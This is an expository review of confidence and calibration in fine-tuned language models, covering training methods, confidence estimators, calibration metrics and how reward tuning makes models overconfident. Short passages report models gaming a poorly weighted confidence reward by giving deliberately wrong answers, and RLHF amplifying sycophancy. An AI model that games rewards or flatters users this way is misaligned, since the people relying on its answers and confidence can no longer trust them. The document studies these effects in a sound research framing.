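# Do fine-tuned language models know when they are wrong? Evidence on confidence and error detection

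## What it means for a model's confidence to flag its errors

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and a program picks one and appends it to the text. Wrong answers produced this way are as fluent as right ones, so researchers have looked for a number that could accompany an answer and help identify errors. They call this number confidence, an estimate, taken from the model, of the probability that the answer is correct.

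Almost every model in public use has been fine-tuned, meaning it was trained further after it learned to predict text. Fine-tuning changes the probabilities that confidence comes from, so a result about the original model may not hold for the fine-tuned one. The word "confidence" also covers several different measurements, and a measurement can succeed in one respect while failing in another.

### From base model to tuned model

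Training starts from random parameters. In pretraining, the first phase, each step adjusts the parameters so that the network gives more probability to the token that actually came next in a passage of real text. As van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues write in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the quantity to maximise is

$$L(\mathcal{U}) = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

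where $u_i$ is the token at position $i$, $k$ is the number of earlier tokens in view and $\Theta$ stands for the parameters. The result is a base model. Nothing in the objective refers to a user or a request, and a base model may continue a question with an answer or with four more questions. Researchers who test base models therefore often put a few solved examples in front of the question, a practice known as few-shot prompting.

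Instruction tuning makes solved examples in the prompt unnecessary. In the standard account, *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions, with ten hand-written templates for each, and trained a 137-billion-parameter base model on the mixture. For each test task, they left every dataset of the same kind out of training. Without solved examples, the tuned model beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. The method still trains the model to predict text, but the text now consists of requests followed by good responses.

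Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a different signal, human preference. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to make the InstructGPT models. Hired labellers first wrote demonstrations of good responses, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The labellers then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a labeller would prefer. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that its outputs earned higher scores from the reward model. The datasets were small by the standards of pretraining, with about 13,000 prompts for the demonstrations, 33,000 for the rankings and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Yet labellers preferred the outputs of a tuned model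 with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

The last step usually carries a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response, $r$ for the reward and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the model before this step, the tuned model $\pi$ should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$$

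The KL divergence measures how far the two probability distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets the price of the difference. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the best model for this objective fixes the reward up to a term that depends on the prompt alone, and that this term cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt. They could therefore write the loss directly in the model's own probabilities. Write $\rho(y) = \pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the factor by which training has changed the probability of a response. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred one $y_l$ the loss is then

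$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training on this loss makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other, with the starting model as the baseline. In mathematics and programming, developers can drop the human judge altogether: a program checks the result and returns a reward of +1 or −1, a method that van Duijn and colleagues describe under the name of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

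Preference labels record which response people liked, and a checker's reward records whether a result was right. Neither sets a target for the probability that the model should attach to its answer, so tuning might well disturb confidence. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense tested six instruction-tuned models, and all six had larger calibration errors than their base versions.

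Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) concerns something else, namely which parameters the training may change, and developers can combine it with any of the objectives above. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each chosen weight matrix $W_0$ and add to it the product of two thin matrices, so that an input $x$ produces

$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has size $d \times r$ and $A$ has size $r \times k$, with $r$ much smaller than $d$ or $k$. In some tests, an $r$ of one or two was enough. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original. For GPT-3, the method cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and the size of the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A company can therefore keep one large model and a small adapter for each job.

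The literature on confidence uses "fine-tuned" in two senses. In the first, developers have made a model into a general assistant through instruction tuning, RLHF, DPO or some sequence of them. In the second, someone has adapted a model to a narrow task, such as turning questions into database queries, often with LoRA and often starting from an assistant. Making an assistant changes how the model responds on every subject, while narrow tuning pushes it towards the answers in one dataset. Findings about the confidence of one kind of model therefore need to be tested on the other kind before they can be assumed to hold there.

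### Five ways to obtain a confidence

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts the methods of estimating confidence that need no extra training into three groups, which use token probabilities, the consistency of repeated answers, or the model's own words. Splitting the first group into two procedures and adding probes gives five methods. A question from Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) can illustrate all five: who was the third president of the United States? The paper's five sample answers are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington. Jefferson is correct. The probabilities below are invented for this example.

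The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to read the probability it assigns to its answer. If a question has four lettered options, Jefferson is option B, and the model gives the token "B" a probability of 0.60, then its answer is B and its confidence is 0.60. Free-text answers are harder to score. One can multiply the probabilities of the successive tokens, but the model may split its probability between "Jefferson", "Thomas Jefferson" and a full sentence, which all mean the same thing. For this reason, Kadavath and colleagues consider it crucial that the model sees the options before choosing among them.

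P(True) avoids the problem of wording by asking the model a second question about the answer. The researcher shows the model the original question with a proposed answer, "Thomas Jefferson", and asks whether the proposed answer is (A) true or (B) false. The probability of "(A)", say 0.80, is the confidence. Interfaces often report the logarithm of this probability, and *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) describes how to convert it back. Kadavath and colleagues also tried listing all five sampled answers before asking about one of them, which improved the judgements on short-answer tasks. They note that a language model typically has no explicit way of telling whether it produced the proposed answer or someone else supplied it. P(True) is primarily a question about the world (was Jefferson the third president?) and only indirectly about the model.

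Researchers measure verbal confidence by asking the model to state how confident it is. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* uses a prompt that contains the question and the model's full response, asks for a score from 0 to 100, and divides that score by 100. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues instead offer seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high", and place them at equal intervals between 0 and 1. Anyone who can prompt the model can use this method, since it needs no access to probabilities. However, the stated confidence is itself generated text, and nothing guarantees that it is connected to the process that produced the answer.

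A program that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities will often produce different answers to the same question. Agreement among samples takes the share that give the most common answer as the confidence. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ten responses of which seven agree, for a confidence of 0.7. Two of the five answers about the third president name Jefferson and the others all differ, so the confidence in Jefferson is 0.4. The calculation measures how consistent the answers are, not whether they are correct. Had four of the five answers been "John Adams", it would have given 0.8 to an error, and more samples would not have helped. How well consistency indicates correctness depends on how often the model repeats the same mistake.

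The fifth way is to compute confidence from the network's activations, the long list of numbers each layer produces while processing text, instead of from its output. A probe is a small classifier that maps these numbers to a confidence. A linear probe does this using a weighted sum, with weights fitted on questions for which the researcher already knows whether the model succeeds. Yang and colleagues average the activations at the last token of the question across the layers and train a linear probe on the result; for the question about the president, it might return 0.45. Kadavath and colleagues used a closely related method they called P(IK), for "I know". They drew 30 answers to each training question, and if 20 were right and 10 wrong, they entered the question in the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They added a new output to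 the network to make this prediction, but they also trained the rest of the network with it, so P(IK) is less purely a measure of information the network already contained.

These procedures also differ in timing. Answer-token probability arises as the model produces the answer. P(True) and verbal confidence normally come afterward, and agreement requires several complete answers. A probe on the last token of the question comes before any answer exists. Researchers can change the timing of some of these measures. Yang and colleagues reworded both P(True) and verbal confidence to ask the model whether it could answer the question, without showing it an answer. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models for self-consistency, calls an estimate made at that point question-conditioned. A probe can also read the activations at the end of a finished answer.

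The timing limits what a confidence can do. Before the answer, there is a single number for the question, and it has to serve for whichever answer the random draw then produces. Suppose the model names Jefferson in 40% of draws. The best possible forecast is 0.4, and it is the same for the draws that say "Jefferson" as for those that say "Monroe". Yang and colleagues put this into a formula. If $\mu$ is the share of draws that are correct, $s$ the confidence and $C$ the outcome of one draw (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), then on average over draws

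$$\mathbb{E}\left[(s - C)^2\right] = (s - \mu)^2 + \mu(1 - \mu)$$

The first term on the right vanishes when $s$ equals $\mu$, leaving the second, which here is $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$. A confidence given after the answer could in principle remove the second term too, because it can be high for "Jefferson" and low for "Monroe". Low confidence before an answer indicates a hard question, but only confidence given after the answer can identify which draw is wrong. This difference matters in practice. When Yang and colleagues sampled one answer per question from a small instruction-tuned model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, on trivia questions, the questions it got wrong included some that it nearly always got right on other draws.

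### Calibration and discrimination

Once there is a confidence for each answer, one can ask whether the numbers are right as probabilities. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as follows: among all predictions with confidence $p$, a share $p$ is correct. Of a hundred predictions at 0.8, eighty should be right. No finite test can check this for every value of $p$, so researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

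$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\, \left|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

where $n$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ the number in bin $m$, and acc and conf the share of correct answers and the average confidence in that bin. Zero is best. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, and the choice can change the result.

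Or one can ask whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. This is discrimination, and the usual score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. One need not draw the curve to understand it. Take every pair of one right answer $i$ and one wrong answer $j$, with confidences $c_i$ and $c_j$, and count how often the right one has the higher confidence, with half a point for a tie:

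$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-} \sum_{i \in +} \sum_{j \in -} \left( \mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j] \right)$$

Here $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all would not change it.

The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome,

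$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - o_i)^2$$

with $o_i$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a confidence of 0.5 on everything earns 0.25.

Poor calibration often has a cheap remedy. A network computes a raw score, or logit, for each option and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. In temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed for calibration, one divides all the logits $z$ by a single number $T$ first:

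$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Temperature scaling divides a model's scores by a number $T$, which is fitted on a separate set of questions with known answers. A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them. The highest-scoring option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. On one image classifier the method reduced ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, and Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected the calibration of an RLHF model with a $T$ of 2.5. When there are only two options, as in P(True), dividing by $T$ also keeps every confidence in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. With more options the order can shift. Temperature scaling can therefore make a confidence more accurate as a probability, but it is not a way to make a model better at telling its wrong answers from its right ones.

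### One hundred answers

A small invented example shows how far the two properties can come apart. Two models each answer 100 questions, and each gets 70 right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the 70 right answers | 70% | 99% |
| Confidence on the 30 wrong answers | 70% | 98% |
| ECE (ten bins of equal width) | 0 | 0.29 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.29 |

All of Model A's answers fall into one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so the calibration error is zero. All 2,100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are tied in confidence, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. The Brier score is $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$. Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help someone decide which answers to check by hand.

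Model B's answers also all fall in one bin, from 90% to 100%. Their average confidence is 0.987 and their accuracy is 0.70, so the ECE is 0.287. The Brier score is $0.7 \times 0.01^2 + 0.3 \times 0.98^2 = 0.288$, which is worse than Model A's. But Model B's confidence flags every error, because the right answer has the higher confidence in all 2,100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Anyone who learned to set the threshold at 98.5% could catch all 30 errors.

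Users have to learn that Model B's 98% means a wrong answer, because at first it looks like near certainty. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give a very similar example, with 100% on right answers and 99% on wrong ones. They conclude that both calibration and discrimination matter, since without calibration the user misreads the score, and without discrimination the score doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. Poor calibration is the less serious defect because it can be corrected afterward. Given a set of answers already marked right or wrong, one can map 99% to 100% and 98% to 0%, which makes Model B perfect on all three scores. Temperature scaling could not do this, since with two options it never moves a confidence from above one half to below it, but a more flexible correction could. No such mapping can fix Model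 A, because it gives every answer the same confidence. Released models can resemble Model B. Servajean and Servajean found that on some tasks Mistral-Medium-2508 used essentially two points of a five-point confidence scale.

A model's confidence might show good calibration and good discrimination only because it tracks how hard questions are in general. Most readers can guess, without knowing anything about a particular language model, that it will do better on the third president of the United States than on the third mayor of a small town. Confidence based only on such differences could earn a respectable AUROC on a test that mixes easy and hard questions. Kadavath and colleagues raise this worry about their own P(IK), which might have learned how hard a question is for models in general instead of whether this model can answer it, as intended. They acknowledge that their experiments only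 partly address the worry. Such confidence might be a useful warning, but it would be a stretch to call it awareness of the model's own errors.

We therefore need evidence on three questions about a tuned model's confidence. Is it calibrated, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time? Is it generally higher for right answers than for wrong ones? And does it draw on the model's own state, or could someone who had seen only the questions predict the errors just as well?

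## Theory: why text prediction favours calibration and tuning can undo it

The pretraining objective given earlier, with its sign reversed, is the log loss, which many papers call cross-entropy. If the model gave a token probability $p$, the loss on that token is $-\log p$. This is close to zero when $p$ is close to 1 and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0, so a confident mistake adds far more loss than a hesitant one.

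Suppose a base model answers a large group of two-option questions, gives 70% to its preferred option every time, and is right on 60% of them. Its average loss is $-0.6\log 0.7 - 0.4\log 0.3 \approx 0.696$. Had it given 60% instead, the loss would have been 0.673. In general, if $q$ is the share of right answers and $p$ the confidence,

$$L(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p), \qquad L'(p) = \frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}$$

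The slope is zero only where $p = q$, so if confidence and accuracy differ, a simple adjustment would lower the loss. For example, if the model gives 70% in cases where it is right 60% of the time, it could give 60% instead. If training works at all well, it should already have made that adjustment.

In an older form of the argument, the predictor with the lowest possible loss is calibrated because it gives the true probabilities. But no real network reaches that optimum. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a local condition is enough. A predictor is close to calibrated if no adjustment of its outputs from a certain family of smooth functions would reduce the loss by much. They also proved the converse, that a nearly calibrated predictor meets this condition.

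The image classifiers of Guo and colleagues also learned from log loss, yet they were badly overconfident. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that developers of classifiers care about accuracy and often keep training while the loss on unseen images rises, whereas developers of language models watch the loss on unseen text and stop before it rises. The argument thus depends on how people train as well as on the loss they choose. It also supports only a limited conclusion. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use a weak form of calibration, which compares the total probability the model gives to the strings it rates as likely with the total probability of those strings in real text. They note that a model that gives every string the same probability passes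 this test perfectly, even though it has learned nothing about language.

### From tokens to whole answers

The argument so far covers single tokens, which is enough for multiple-choice questions. In free text, the same answer can be worded in different ways, such as "Paris" or "It's Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues therefore group a model's possible answers by meaning and call the probability of the largest group the model's semantic confidence. They estimate it from 50 sampled answers, so in practice it is the agreement among samples described earlier. A model is semantically calibrated if its semantic confidence matches its accuracy. For example, the largest group should be the right answer for 70% of the questions where it holds 70% of the probability.

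They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when its loss cannot be lowered by making the largest group of answers more or less likely, by an amount that depends only on the group's size. They then assume that pretraining has already found every adjustment of this kind that is easy to learn.

This adjustment is less obviously easy than one for single tokens. The network produces one token at a time, so to make Paris answers rarer it has to change the probability of the first word, including words like "It's" that could begin any answer. It can do this only if it can predict how its own answers will be distributed before writing anything, though it doesn't have to predict which answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if such predictions are available at each point in the answer, a small addition to the network could make the adjustment.

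The theory therefore predicts semantic calibration only when the model has learned from log loss, the questions resemble its training text, and the model can predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone. A base model that answers directly should usually meet these conditions. One that reasons step by step before answering a hard mathematics problem should not, because it cannot predict from the question which answers its reasoning will produce. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration in models tuned with RLHF, DPO or verifiable rewards, but it does not imply that they must be miscalibrated. Supervised fine-tuning on example responses still uses log loss, so the theory still applies, at least for questions like those in the tuning data.

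In more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including the small ones. Many tuned models were not. Base models that reasoned step by step on mathematics were underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a small plurality of the samples. To test the mechanism more directly, the researchers trained small LoRA adapters to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question. Calibration error was low where the adapters succeeded. This is encouraging, but most of the failures came from step-by-step reasoning, so the correlation between adapter success and calibration depends largely on the contrast between that and direct answering.

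Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that they fully prove only the equivalence between calibration and the absence of useful adjustments. For the other steps, they prove weaker, related statements. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) also appears to contradict the theory, reporting an ECE above 0.3, always from overconfidence, for every "base" model it tested on competition mathematics. But reinforcement learning papers often use "base" for whatever model their training starts from, which may already be an assistant, and competition problems usually require the kind of reasoning the theory excludes. Still, the result shows that the claim "base models are calibrated" is too broad.

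### What a reward does to the probabilities

Reinforcement learning replaces log loss with the objective given earlier, a reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. One can work out exactly which probabilities are best under it. For a single prompt, and with $\beta$ again as the price of drifting, the tuned probabilities $\pi(y)$ should maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

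subject to summing to 1. As *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out in an appendix, one adds a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

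where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The new probability is proportional to the old one times $\exp(r/\beta)$. For two answers $a$ and $b$, the old odds are multiplied by $\exp\left((r(a)-r(b))/\beta\right)$.

If a calibrated model splits its probability 60/40 between two answers on a large group of questions, the first answer is right on 60% of them. If the first answer earns 0.2 more reward than the second and $\beta$ is 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds in its favour by $e^{0.2/0.1} \approx 7.39$, from 1.5:1 to about 11.1:1. The model now gives the first answer a probability of 92%, but that answer is still right only 60% of the time, so the model is overconfident by 32 percentage points. Neither the reward nor the penalty includes anything to correct this.

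The reward gap could come from people's preferences. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models scored confident responses higher whether or not they were correct. The same gap can arise without any such preference. Suppose a program gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model cannot distinguish the questions where its favourite answer is right from those where it is wrong. The favourite then earns 0.6 on average across these questions and the alternative 0.4, a gap of 0.2, so even a perfectly accurate checker produces the same 92/8 split. Always giving the likelier answer maximises the number of right answers, and the penalty only slows the movement in that direction. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about reward maximisation in general.

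*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a more general result from the formula. For any measurable property $g$ of a response, such as its correctness or its agreement with the user, tuning changes the average of $g$ by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

with both quantities computed over the starting model's responses. Whatever went together with high reward there becomes more common. If that was correctness, accuracy rises. If it was flattery, flattery rises, and the two can rise together.

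The formula describes the ideal result of training, which actual training may not reach. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) applies it to both RLHF and DPO but calls it a simplifying assumption. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested how far off the formula can be, using toy models that predict each symbol from the previous one and so cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly. With $\beta$ at 0.02, nearly all of the trained models' outputs earned the reward, but the models had collapsed onto a few outputs and lost more diversity than the formula predicts. On average, about 70% of their probability would have to move to match the ideal distribution, compared with 36% for the best model of the same type.

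### When rescaling can repair the damage

We can correct this overconfidence afterward as long as the questions stay in the same order of confidence. The table shows the formula's results, with $\beta$ at 0.1, for four groups of questions on which the starting model was calibrated.

| Group | Confidence before tuning, and share right | Reward gap for the favoured answer | Confidence after tuning |
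|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.2 | 92% |
| B | 80% | 0.2 | 97% |
| C | 80% | 0 | 80% |
| D | 92% | 0 | 92% |

If a test contained only groups A and B, the damage would be easy to reverse. B still ranks above A, and subtracting 2 from the log odds restores both original values. A single temperature would not restore both exactly, because temperature scaling divides the log odds, and A needs a temperature of 5.9 while B needs 2.4. Temperature scaling is exact only where tuning has raised the old probabilities to a power, a change that *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) distinguishes from training on a task reward.

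With A and C the order reverses, so the answers that are right 60% of the time now carry more confidence than those that are right 80% of the time. A and D are worse because both end at 92% confidence. No function of the confidence alone can separate them again, and a user who sees 92% cannot tell whether to expect 60% or 92% accuracy. Rescaling can therefore repair tuning when the reward gap is the same for every question or grows with the model's original confidence, but it fails when the gap varies for reasons unrelated to correctness.

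By this standard, a checker's reward should do less harm than human preference. In the idealised case above, the average gap for a favourite that is right with probability $p$ is $2p - 1$, which rises with $p$, so the questions stay in the same order. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, give a reason to doubt this. They analyse GRPO, a common algorithm for training with verifiable rewards, which samples several responses to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They show that GRPO in effect increases the difference in average log-probability per token between right and wrong responses, summed over all pairs. Because the sum is linear, a given increase counts the same whether or not the pair is already in the right order, so the sum can grow while the ranking gets worse. In their experiments, accuracy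 rose during training while AUROC fell.

The proof shows only that GRPO doesn't guarantee a better ranking. Wang and colleagues suggest that the ranking got worse because training overfits easy examples and makes both right and wrong responses more probable. Their AUROC compares responses to the same question, so a model could get worse at choosing among its own attempts and still give lower confidence to hard questions than to easy ones.

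### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Tuning also affects whether a model answers at all. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the tests developers use to judge their models favour guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used right-or-wrong grading. If the best guess is right with probability $p$, guessing earns $p$ on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of guessing a stranger's birthday, which has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring, while admitting ignorance has none.

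Their remedy is to subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer and to state this in the question. Answering then pays on average when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ turns this into $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. For thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% the penalties are 1, 3 and 9 points. (The 2025 paper misprints the second as 2.)

The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but how far it explains actual errors is less certain. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that the analysis names both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes and does not separate them empirically. A benchmark is also not a training reward. According to Kalai and colleagues, benchmarks influence training because developers choose data, architectures and algorithms with an eye to the scores. This is a plausible claim about the industry, but the mathematics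 does not prove it. Stating the penalty for wrong answers also does not solve the problem by itself. When Kalai and colleagues put the scoring rule into each question of a factual test, all four of the leading models they tried scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had never answered.

The argument is also about a model's behaviour, which is separate from its confidence. Under right-or-wrong grading, a model should answer every question, but its token probabilities or activations could still perfectly separate its good guesses from its bad ones.

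### A reward for accurate confidence

A reward for correctness alone does not depend on the confidence a model states with its answer, as *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out. Training also cannot simply reinforce whichever samples happen to be calibrated. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) sampled 64 reasoned answers per question and found that the probability of the final answer token was almost always close to 1, whether the answer was right or wrong, which left hardly any variation for a reward to select from.

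The reward therefore has to score the confidence itself, and the Brier score does this correctly. Let the answer be right with probability $p$, let $c$ be the reported confidence and $o$ the outcome, and let the reward be $-(c-o)^2$. Its expected value is

$$-\left[p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2\right] = -(c-p)^2 - p(1-p)$$

This is Yang and colleagues' formula with the sign reversed. Only the first term depends on $c$, and it is highest only at $c = p$, so reporting the true probability is the single best policy. Statisticians call a score with this property a strictly proper scoring rule.

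Similar-looking rewards lack the property. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes the absolute error, $-|c-o|$, as a penalty to protect calibration. Its expected value is $-p - c(1-2p)$, which is linear in $c$, so the best report is 1 whenever $p$ is above one half and 0 whenever it is below. The penalty would therefore encourage overconfidence. At $p = 0.6$, for example, reporting 1 earns −0.40, while the truthful 0.6 earns −0.48. ECE would also be a poor target. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can push ECE towards zero by reporting its overall accuracy on every question, as Model A did in the example of one hundred answers.

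The proof for the Brier reward assumes that $p$ is fixed, but a model in training can also change its answers. Under the Brier reward alone, a deliberately wrong answer with a reported confidence of 0 earns the maximum reward. Researchers who train with such rewards therefore add a point for correctness. If the Brier term has weight $w$, a model that reports its confidence truthfully earns $p - w\,p(1-p)$ on average. For $w$ up to 1, this average rises with $p$, so the model earns more by giving answers that are more likely to be correct. With $w = 3$, however, an honest attempt with a 20% chance of success earns −0.28 on average, while a deliberate error earns 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found this kind of gaming in practice, with badly designed rewards lowering accuracy mainly on the harder questions.

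Another limit holds for any choice of weights. If a model cannot tell two questions apart, it can do no better than report its average accuracy across the two as its confidence in each. A proper reward favours reports that reflect what the model can detect about its own reliability, and may lead it to detect more, but does not ensure that there is more to detect.

### What calibration leaves out

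Calibration is a property of averages, so Model A's perfect calibration does not require its 30 errors to differ in any way, even internally, from its 70 right answers.

Repeated sampling can expose some errors, because a model that lacks a fact tends to spread its probability over many candidates. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of one of the researchers, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Repeated sampling may not expose a misconception that recurs in the training text, because log loss trains a model to match its text. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the mathematical framework behind much of this theory treats whatever the distribution of documents contains as fact. A model may have learned such a misconception as thoroughly as a truth, and from the same sort of text. Nakkiran and colleagues accordingly exempt TruthfulQA, a test built from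 common human misconceptions, from their prediction of calibration.

The log-loss argument gives some reason to expect that a well-trained base model has no internal sign of its confident errors. If an easily usable feature of the model's internal state separated its errors from its right answers, using that feature would have lowered the loss on accurate text, so training should have made the model less confident on the errors. The confident errors that remain would then be mostly those without such a feature. This reasoning doesn't carry over to a model tuned on rewards, because a reward can push the output probabilities up while the activations still differ between a firm belief and a guess.

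## How the choice of score can create or hide error detection

A score meant to measure whether a fine-tuned model's confidence flags its errors can change even when the model gets no better or worse at recognising them. The choice of bins, the model's accuracy, the difficulty of the task and mistakes by an automatic grader can all affect the score.

### Bins and accuracy

In the example of one hundred answers, Model B gave 99% to its 70 right answers and 98% to its 30 wrong ones, and with all of them in one bin its ECE was 0.287. With a boundary at 98.5% there would be two bins, and

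$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.7 \times |1 - 0.99| + 0.3 \times |0 - 0.98| = 0.301$$

In the single bin, slight underconfidence on the right answers cancels a little of the overconfidence on the wrong ones. This cancelling happens only within a bin, so splitting a bin can raise the ECE or leave it unchanged, but never lower it.

The effect is small here, but it can be large. Suppose Model A's confidences differed very slightly around 70%, and each answer had its own bin. Every right answer would then contribute an error of about 0.3 and every wrong one about 0.7, giving an ECE of 0.42 instead of 0. Using too few bins hides miscalibration, while using too many makes chance variation look like miscalibration. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECESweep, which keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. A simpler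 remedy is to repeat the calculation with different numbers of bins. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) did this with 5 to 25 bins for two models on a multilingual test. It describes its conclusions as robust because the Brier score and AUROC, which need no bins, showed the same trends across languages.

A more serious problem is that ECE can fall just because a model gets more answers right. Suppose two models both give 98% confidence to their right answers and 92% to their wrong ones, so that all answers fall in the same one of ten bins. If the first model is right 60% of the time, its average confidence is 0.956 and its ECE is 0.356. If the second is right 80% of the time, its average confidence is 0.968 and its ECE is 0.168. The Brier score also halves, from 0.34 to 0.17. Yet the second model is just as confident in its wrong answers as the first. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models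 via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns of the extreme case, where a very accurate model gives high confidence to every answer and has a deceptively low ECE.

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* gives the general rule. Let $a$ be the accuracy, and let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the average confidence on right and wrong answers. If the model is overconfident in every bin, then

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \mu_0 - a\,(1 - \mu_1 + \mu_0)$$

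which falls in a straight line as accuracy rises. To see how much this matters in practice, the researchers compared eight pairs of models on five test sets. Some pairs consisted of a small and a large model from one family, others of the same model with more and less reasoning before the answer. The larger one model's lead in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other's, with a correlation of −0.67.

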